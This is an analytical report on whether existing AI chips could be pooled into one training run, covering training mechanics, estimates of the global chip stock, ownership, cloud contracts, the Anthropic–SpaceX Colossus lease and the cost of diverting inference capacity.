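# Consolidating the world's existing AI compute into one training run

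## What it would mean to put existing AI chips into one training run

AI developers build and run their models on AI chips, processors made for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that the world had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100s in operation at the end of 2025. Most were being used to answer users, choose advertisements, run experiments or do work for renters, rather than to train a new frontier model. Consolidating compute means taking chips like these, already installed and powered, and using them to train one model together. A firm might do this by stopping other work on its own chips and renting more from others, or a government might order it.

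The usual way to get a bigger training run is to order more chips, then wait for the factories, the buildings and the power. The attraction of consolidating existing chips is speed, since it avoids the wait for the factories. But consolidation doesn't add to the world's supply of chips, so it has to take every chip from some other use.

Pooling ownership of the chips is different from putting them into one training run. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for nationalizing the AI companies, but a government could do that without changing what any chip is used for. An organization with many chips may also prefer to run a hundred experiments on 10,000 chips each, none of which needs to exchange data with the others, rather than one large training run.

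A *training run* is one continuous, coordinated computation that produces one model. A *fleet* is all the chips an organization can use, whatever they are doing. A *project* is the organization itself, including its budget and legal powers. Even at companies whose whole business is AI, a single run uses far less than the whole fleet. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had access to chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run on 100,000 H100s would have occupied about 6% of its fleet. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that in 2027 a leading company would use about 35% of its chips for research experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data, and only 20% for training runs proper.

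### How a model is trained

A model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, with a fixed recipe for using them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the numbers. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of text (and often images or other data) piece by piece, and the work goes round in a cycle:

1. The chips take a *batch* of data, typically millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it.
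2. They compute the *loss*, a number for how bad the predictions were.
3. They work backwards through the model to get the *gradient*, which gives, for every parameter, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the loss.
4. They make the *update*: each parameter moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient).

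Then the next batch comes in. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, and the cycles have to happen in order, because update 5,001 starts from the parameters that update 5,000 produced. Chips can share the work within a cycle, but they can't start a later cycle early, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that constraint. Enlarging the batch lets more chips work on each cycle, but beyond a certain size (the critical batch size), extra data per update saves little time.

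There are two basic ways to share a cycle among chips. *Model parallelism* splits one copy of the model across several chips. Large models need this because they don't fit in one chip's memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them would hold the parameters with no room for anything else. Engineers can put different layers on different chips, split individual layers across chips, or, if the model has specialist sub-networks called experts, put different experts on different chips. The chips then have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly during every prediction.

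*Data parallelism* makes many copies of the model and gives each a share of the batch. If one copy takes 100 chips, then 100,000 chips hold 1,000 copies, and each copy handles 16,000 tokens of a 16-million-token batch. Every copy computes a gradient from its own share, and the average of the 1,000 gradients is the gradient for the whole batch. A network operation called the *all-reduce* adds up the gradients and returns the total to every copy, so all the copies make the same update and stay identical. In the trillion-parameter example, each copy's gradient is two terabytes if the chips store it at two bytes a number, and the gradients have to be combined at every update. In the standard method, no copy can move on until the slowest has delivered its gradient, so adding an idle chip a thousand kilometers away does not automatically help.

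After pretraining comes *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts (called rollouts), and updates make the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant, whereas pretraining loss measures only how well the raw model compresses text. Running the finished model for users is *inference*. It involves no gradients or updates, and users' requests are independent of one another, so a company can serve millions of people from many small groups of chips with modest links between them. Much of the world's installed capacity is in fleets that do this work.

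The second stage makes "one run" slightly ambiguous. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data now use enough compute that an estimate has to specify whether it includes them.

### The size of a run

The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training:

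**run size = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilization × seconds**

Peak speed is in operations per second (FLOP/s). Utilization is the fraction of that peak that ends up as useful training arithmetic; the rest goes on waiting for memory, for the network, for repairs. Dean assumes 40%, and so do Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. For 100,000 H100s, then:

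100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 16 times the compute that Berg and Ho give for GPT-4, and slightly less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP they give for Grok 3, the largest run they knew of in mid-2025. It is also more than some of the best models of 2026 needed. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses this figure. The same 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

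Precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, can change these figures by a factor of two on the same hardware. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with 16-bit ones. With the 8-bit peak, the formula gives 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same chips over the same hundred days. The doubling is a real gain if the developer can train in 8-bit arithmetic without harming the model, but it is an error if the run used 16-bit arithmetic and the estimator used the 8-bit peak by mistake. Berg and Ho include a factor of 2 for 8-bit arithmetic in their formula, so their totals need halving before they are compared with a 16-bit figure.

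Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them to *H100-equivalents* (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, and uses 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, which gives the H100 the same score at either precision (about 988 trillion operations a second × 16 bits, or 1,975 trillion × 8).

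Both methods work well as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. That apparently isn't true of Nvidia's Rubin generation, which Vladimir Nesov, replying in the backslashN thread, puts at 4.4 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit. If he is right, a Rubin fleet that counts as a million H100e at 8 bits would do only as much 16-bit training as about 450,000 H100s. H100e also leaves out memory and networking, which is a serious omission for a consolidated run because a million H100e scattered over forty sites counts the same as a million on one campus.

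### Where the idea comes from

The idea has its clearest early statement in a forecasting model. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. The model's main variable is the "effective compute" in the largest training run, which is the product of software quality, hardware performance per dollar, and dollars spent on the run. Davidson then splits the last factor in two:

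**spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × share of the world's compute in that run**

The world's stock of AI chips grows only as fast as industry can make them, but the share used by the largest training run can grow without any new chips, so a small share leaves room for a sudden jump. The full *Takeoff speeds report* estimated that one run could realistically use at most about 10% of a year's global compute, for example 30% of the world's chips for four months. The largest public run in mid-2022 used around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10% of the world's annual capacity was between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the largest run could have grown a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold on existing hardware. Davidson expected this possible increase to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030, as runs grew faster than the stock of chips.

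Those numbers are old, and they cover much more hardware than today's counts of AI chips. The lower capacity figure includes every discrete graphics processor in the world, and the upper one adds the graphics processors built into devices such as laptops, plus the huge number of slower general-purpose processors in devices such as phones. On newer figures, a run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days uses ten million chip-days, about 0.2% of the 4.4 to 5.8 billion that a stock of 12 to 16 million H100e provides in a year. Raising that share to Davidson's 10% would make the run some 45 to 60 times larger. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace the stock would take about three and a half years to grow as much. The increase from raising the share can happen only once, because after the share reaches its ceiling, the largest run can grow only as fast as the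 stock does.

In Davidson's model, the jump matters more if AI is closer to full automation. If full automation needs 10,000 times the effective compute of 20% automation (the best guess), human investment alone takes about eight years to close the gap, and raising the share of compute that goes to one training run covers only part of it. If full automation needs only 100 times as much, human investment alone takes two or three years, and the rising share covers about half of the gap.

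The model's weak point is its assumption about how fast the share can rise. Davidson's summary gives the rate as about threefold a year and, in the same sentence, as 72% growth, which is only about a doubling under the report's convention of continuous growth. The full report calls its figure a "wild guess", names the engineering of training across very many chips as the main barrier, and leaves open how long that would take to solve. The 10% ceiling is also a judgment. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* similarly assumes that a company could muster 10 to 40% of existing chip supply for a distributed run. Davidson's concrete example of a fast jump relies on new hardware, with a big actor buying most of a year's output from Nvidia or from TSMC, the company that manufactures its chips. The model therefore shows why a higher share would matter without showing that anyone could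 reach it using chips already installed in other owners' data centers.

Proposals for a national AI project brought consolidation into policy discussions. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons mislead AI policy. The comparison also fits consolidation poorly, since the Manhattan Project mostly built new plants. Berg and Ho made pooling private compute one of three defining features of such a project, but their headline figure, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, depends largely on chips that did not yet exist.

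Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. They enlarge the fleet but hold fixed the fraction of it that goes into the biggest run. The figure of 45 to 60 above is higher because it also requires the owner to stop most of the fleet's existing work and make nearly all of the fleet work as one machine.

### The order of the job

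Anyone planning such a run, or judging a claim that one is possible, has to answer the questions in order, because each answer limits the next.

1. Count the chips that exist and work, and find out who controls them.
2. Gain control of enough of them, by contract or by law.
3. Connect them, first within a site and then between sites, and check whether the delays leave time for the required sequence of updates.
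4. Divide the work among chips of different ages and makers, and find other jobs, such as rollouts, for those that cannot join the main computation.
5. Prepare the software and data, and keep the run going as parts fail.
6. Work out the size of the run that remains, what it would buy, and what the chips would otherwise have done.

The losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a government can command 30% of the world's chips, can connect half of those, and can use three quarters of the connected chips in the same run. It could then train with about 11% of the world's chips, and imperfect utilization would reduce the effective compute further.

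## Counting the chips that exist and who controls them

Nobody keeps a register of AI chips. Most public figures for the world's stock come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and data on power and buildings. Its estimates of sales, ownership and use share many inputs, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The best checks are the few actual figures that chipmakers have published.

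### How the estimates work

Nvidia's chips are the easiest to count, because the company reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. At about $28,000 for a chip of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives), $10 billion of revenue means some 355,000 chips. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that outside China the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells, the next generation, through October. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells, double the number of packages shipped, because Nvidia now counts the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs.

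Google doesn't publish TPU volumes, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates them from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 fiscal year, 65 to 70% of it from custom AI processors. Subtracting Meta's share of nearly $1 billion leaves $7 to 7.5 billion from Google. To convert that revenue into a number of chips, the paper estimates what each TPU generation costs to make and adds Broadcom's margin, which gives a price of about $4,100 for a v6e and $12,000 for a v7. The weak point is the mix of generations. A January 2026 revision to the mix raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their computing power by 36%.

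The estimate of Amazon's Trainium chips by You and colleagues was far too high. They used satellite analysis and company statements to count about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips on two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi. They judged this to be half of the total, so they estimated 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon then disclosed a total of 1.4 million, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) now uses as a check. Epoch AI has also cut its count for the Indiana campus from a million chips to about 700,000. Satellite images can show that a building is finished, but the number of chips inside and their share of the company's fleet are still guesses.

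Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its Huawei chip counts, and their estimates differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips and 152,000 of the older 910B for 2025, while Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 Ascend chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China.

Estimates of how much compute a single developer uses often start from electricity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but has the rated speed of 2.5 H100s, so a gigawatt of those comes to 1.2 million H100e. The estimate therefore depends on the generation of the chips, and on whether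 the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or the whole building with its cooling, which can take 10 to 70% more power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only the computing equipment, and arrives at 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The same two methods were about a third apart for the end of 2024 (384,000 from power, 506,000 from spending), so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

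Listing known clusters one by one is a poor way to estimate total AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used this method and estimated that its list covered only 10 to 20% of capacity.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for most estimates, usually about 1.5-fold in either direction. The Trainium error was larger than that, but it had little effect on the world total because Amazon's chips are a small part of it. The chipmakers that Epoch AI tracks sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 through the end of 2025. Nvidia sold over 13 million of that, or about two thirds. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, at 0.66 H100e each, come to 0.9 million. Huawei sold about 0.7 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, sold about 35,000. That leaves roughly 5 million for Google and AMD, most of it presumably Google's.

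### From chips sold to chips within reach

Not all of the 20 million were running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips still have to reach a data center and get racks and power. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by late that year the gap was down to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million chips were operating. The higher figure is based on a typical lag of one quarter, and the lower figure on a lag of two. A few months make a large difference because the stock is growing fast. About a fifth of all the chips sold since 2022 were sold in the last quarter of 2025.

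Electricity use gives a rough check on the total. At the wattages above, 16 million H100e would need 13 gigawatts if they were all Blackwells and 23 gigawatts if they were all H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power used by AI computing worldwide in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts. That is consistent with the total, but much too imprecise to distinguish 12 million from 16 million.

Estimates of how fast the stock is growing depend on what is measured. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes 2023, when the amount sold per quarter grew about sixfold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the amount sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate. *AI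 inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts the latest year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold.

Only projections are available for the end of 2026. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected growth similar to 2025's threefold increase, though a footnote allowed for anything from twofold to threefold. Applied to 20 million H100e, that range gives cumulative sales of 40 to 60 million by the end of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom's shipments of TPU compute doubled from its second to its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which is some evidence for the upper half of the range. Nvidia, however, had recognized no sales of its new Rubin generation by the end of July. The arithmetic here uses the end of 2025 because the estimates of ownership and use below are for that date.

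There is no published count of the operating chips fit for training a large model, but sales data give a minimum. Epoch AI's data show sales of 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025, and developers train frontier models on both. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, these chips total about 10.7 million H100e. Adding Trainium2 brings the total to 11.6 million, or some 70% of the 16 million, before counting any TPUs. The remaining chips, whose suitability for training is doubtful, include Nvidia's older A100s, the H20 (a Hopper that Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules) and TPUs such as the v5e and v6e, which Google optimized for cost and inference.

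Older chips can still be useful. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a training cluster built from Hoppers would cost only about 50% more than an equally capable one built from Blackwells. Most of the existing chips are therefore good enough for the training run, but the cables and switches around them are less likely to be.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how many chips someone with money but no legal powers could try to rent. It starts from the 20 million sold and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which leaves about 16 million (the same as the number operating, but only by coincidence). Subtracting the capacity set aside for US frontier labs leaves about 9 million H100e that are commercially available, meaning that their owners are in the business of renting. Many of these chips presumably have paying customers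 already, and some were still in boxes.

### Owners and countries

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, roughly 5 million H100e, and Meta had about 2.3 million. This concentration makes consolidation easier, because five boards could together commit most of the world's AI chips.

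Epoch AI doesn't apply strict legal criteria for ownership, and it attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. Some of the chips it credits to a technology company partly belong to outside investors through a joint venture, and others are collateral for loans. The figures are good enough to show who can decide how a chip is used next week, but a buyer or a government would need to see the contracts.

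Not all chips owned by American companies are in the United States, since these companies also build data centers abroad. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so Epoch AI used customs records to trace where they went. Of the compute acquired worldwide since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is higher by number of chips, about 18%, but its chips are slower on average, partly because of export controls.

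A tenth of 20 million would be 2 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes a much lower estimate based on demand. It estimates that all of China's inference work needs 237,000 H100e running continuously, divides by an assumed 55% utilization to get at least 431,000 installed, and adds about 128,000 for training, for a total under 600,000. A demand estimate is a minimum and misses chips that companies bought ahead of need, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But that alone can't easily explain a gap of more than threefold. The sales count's use of rated speed may explain part of it. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute on that measure, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that rated speed may not match real performance.

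### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs get. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates of the compute that five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
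|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

DeepMind's estimate has the widest interval because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. Anthropic's figure rests largely on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. OpenAI's figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for Microsoft's customers. Including them could raise the figure by up to about 25%, but OpenAI may not be able to use those chips for other work. The data don't yet cover Chinese developers.

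The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating AI compute if the total was 16 million H100e, and 51% if it was 12 million. Epoch AI's statement that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute therefore depends on new chips going into service fairly quickly.

Much of the rest was inside Google and Meta. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and both companies use large models to select advertisements and posts. These systems earn a great deal of money, so their chips are not spare. Epoch AI thinks the compute outside the two companies was probably used by smaller language-model developers and firms that run openly available models, and for work on video, biology and robotics.

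The share of compute outside the leading labs may also shrink. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. A lab that already uses much of the world's compute has less to gain from taking over the rest, and more of the compute it could gather for a single training run would have to come from its own other work.

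### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI doesn't track AI chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel or startups such as Cerebras, and it thinks together they make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has disclosed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The count also excludes gaming processors, which are numerous but poorly suited to large-scale training.

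The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, though the world total may include them because the maker sold them to someone. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, it would have paid for about 90,000 chips, which is under 1% of the world's stock and around 5% of China's. Other smuggling routes would add to that number.

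The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, so the total omits earlier chips. It also still includes chips that have failed or been scrapped. These errors push the total in opposite directions, and both are small while the stock doubles or triples each year, because most chips are less than two years old.

The 20 million figure excludes chips that Nvidia and other makers have built but not sold. It includes chips that buyers have received but not installed, which the 16 million figure leaves out. Neither the unsold nor the uninstalled chips would help much in a rushed project, because they lack a powered, networked building to go into. "Operating" means only that a chip is in service, so a chip that sits idle overnight counts the same as one in constant use.

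### The arithmetic ceiling

By the formula for run size, an H100e running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization contributes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP over 100 days. The table applies this figure to several pools of chips, assuming that 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 and that each country's or owner's share of operating chips matches its share of chips sold.

| Pool of chips | Operating H100e | FLOP in 100 days |
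|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 16 million | 5.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Located in the United States (72%) | 11.5 million | 3.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Owned by the five largest US cloud and internet companies (71%) | 11.4 million | 3.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Owned by Google | 4 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.74 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Located in China (10%) | 1.6 million | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |

If only 12 million were operating, the world figure would fall to 4.1 × 10²⁸. On these numbers, OpenAI used about as much compute as all of China had, although the Chinese figure is the least certain in the table.

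These figures are upper limits, before any discount for technical or legal constraints. They assume that every chip in a pool, wherever it is, stops its current work on the same day and joins one run. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic has at times been the largest AI data center in the world. At the end of 2025 it held about 470,000 H100e, or 3% of the operating stock.

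## Gathering capacity by contract and by cutting other uses

A private firm can reassign the chips it already uses or pay others to give up theirs, but it cannot order anyone to hand them over. Reassigning is faster because it needs nobody else's agreement.

The quickest step for an AI lab is to stop its own experiments. Engineers save a copy of each half-trained model and end the job, which frees the chips the same day. Experiments occupy many chips. Using reported figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (which includes training), and that the research and development share was higher in 2024. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e. If research and development compute was divided as it was in 2024, most of that half was running experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic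 used most of its 2025 compute budget for research and training, according to Epoch AI. Its split has probably moved toward inference since then, because its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Cutting inference is about as quick, at least technically. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, effective the same day (Anthropic, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). It could halve them just as fast. In the months before, it had rationed its service with "aggressive rate caps" (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). Contracts with business customers often promise a level of availability, but the usual penalty for missing it is a credit on the bill, so a lab would fear losing the customer more than paying the penalty.

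A lab may be unable to redirect some of its inference compute to training, because cloud companies run that inference themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Claude sold this way through Amazon, Google and Microsoft used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A lab also can't simply borrow inference chips during off-peak hours. A synchronous training run needs its chips day and night, so they can't serve customers when demand peaks.

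Google and Meta could also take compute from their internal products. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI thinks the company may have shifted some of it to its frontier lab late that year. Management can decide this alone, but engineers then have to shrink or move services that people are using, which probably takes weeks. Chips in Google's cloud division are harder to reassign because they serve outside customers, who have contracts, as well as businesses that use Google's Gemini models.

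### What cloud contracts allow

Cloud companies rent out chips on three broad kinds of terms. A customer with *reserved* capacity commits to pay for a period, commonly one to three years, whether or not it uses the chips. In return, it gets a lower price and a claim on particular capacity. An *on-demand* customer pays by the hour and can leave at any time, but the cloud company doesn't promise to have chips available. *Interruptible* capacity, often called spot capacity, is cheaper still because the cloud company can take it back at short notice. Amazon's standard warning is two minutes and Google's is 30 seconds.

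These terms favor the cloud company over an outside buyer. Google could clear its interruptible customers off its chips within the hour and stop accepting new on-demand jobs. An outsider can rent whatever chips are free, but in a shortage these are few and scattered across many buildings. Interruptible chips are also a poor core for a training run, because the cloud company can reclaim them in the middle of an update.

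Most of the relevant capacity is rented on long contracts, which is reportedly how OpenAI mostly rents. To get chips that another tenant has reserved, a buyer can pay the tenant to give up its remaining time or pay the owner to end the tenant's contract. If the tenant agrees, the buyer could have the chips in days. Otherwise the buyer has to wait out the notice period, if the contract allows the owner to give notice at all.

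A new long-term contract does little for a project that needs compute soon, because the capacity often doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's amended stock-market filing includes $213.8 billion of compute arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that one side can terminate. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that only $4.3 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027.

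### The Colossus lease

The best-documented fast transfer of a large cluster is Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its data centers in Memphis. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (about 300,000 H100e), "within the month". Anthropic's Tom Brown said the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" in the next few days, according to Techopedia.

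SpaceX published the price two weeks later in its own stock-market filing. The passage, which Willison (2026) reproduces, gives a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June while the capacity ramped up, and lets either party leave on 90 days' notice. That is the origin of the widely repeated figure of $15 billion a year, and the two companies have since replaced it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set SpaceX's final prospectus beside the filing that Anthropic made in October:

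| Term | SpaceX prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total over the term | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | after three months | January 2027 and March 2027 (two agreements) |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 nearby, so Anthropic was paying about $5.30 per GPU-hour. But many of those GPUs are much faster than an H100. If the roughly 105,000 outside Colossus 1 were all Blackwells at 2.5 H100e each, the lease covered about 560,000 H100e, at roughly $3 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024. Not all of the difference is a markup on the chips, because the SpaceX fee also covers storage, networking, quick access and the option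 to leave early.

At the same price per chip, the October fee would pay for renting about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic expected to have all of the rented capacity in December.

Anthropic therefore gained the use of about 300,000 H100e in roughly a month, and the rest of the original deal in about two, not counting the time spent negotiating. This was easy because there was one seller, the chips already had buildings and power, and Anthropic already ran its models on Nvidia hardware. SpaceX also had reasons to lease them out. Its AI business had lost $2.469 billion in a quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Musk said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because his team had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to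 fuel Claude Code growth*.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a less flattering account from Bloomberg of why the cluster was free. According to that report, SpaceX had trouble with delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and an aging network and a mixture of chip generations made things worse. Both accounts can be true. Anthropic said the new capacity would go to its paying subscribers, which means inference, and inference doesn't need distant sites to work as one machine. The lease is good evidence that control of a large cluster can pass to a rival within weeks, but weak evidence for consolidating a training run, because it moved the chips from training to serving customers. Anthropic could still use some of the capacity added since June for training.

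The exit clause could cut a training run short. Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease, meaning three months plus 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. A 100-day run started at the beginning of the lease would have been safe. After the first three months, Anthropic can count on only the next 90 days, so a 100-day run could lose its chips shortly before the end. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily rent the capacity to others "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", and in November Musk said he would happily take it back, as 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports. Another company that wanted these chips could therefore try to outbid Anthropic, and SpaceX could deliver them about three months after giving notice.

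Google also rents compute from SpaceX. It pays $920 million a month and can end the contract on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Google probably has few chips to spare if it is renting from a competitor.

Merging with a rival would bring in all of its compute, but it is the slowest route. In the United States, the parties to a large merger normally have to notify the antitrust authorities and wait at least 30 days, and a full investigation of a merger between direct competitors can take a year or more. The buyer would also take on the rival's customers and contracts. A company that bought OpenAI or Anthropic would mostly acquire leases on chips, and the chips' owners might have a right to object.

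### What it costs to cut inference

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports. That is about $183 million a day, or $18.3 billion over 100 days. If the company moved half of its inference chips to a training run for that long, a first estimate of the lost revenue is half of this, **about $9 billion**. The estimate assumes that:

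1. all of the revenue comes from inference
2. the inference chips were fully busy, with no slack to absorb the cut
3. revenue falls in proportion to the chips, so that losing half of them loses half of the sales
4. revenue would otherwise have stayed at the third-quarter level
5. customers come back as soon as the 100 days are over.

The fourth assumption makes the figure too low if sales keep growing. Revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, and another quarter like that would raise the loss to about $13 billion. The third probably makes it too high, since a lab would cut its least profitable users first. If the dropped half of the traffic brought in only a quarter of the revenue, the loss would be about $4.6 billion. The fifth is the most doubtful, because programmers can switch to a competing model in an afternoon. If the episode left Anthropic's revenue 10% lower for a year, that would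 cost another $6.7 billion.

The lab would save little to offset the loss, because it would still be paying for the chips. Customers would face tighter limits, slower answers and probably a waiting list, and their companies may have built products on the service.

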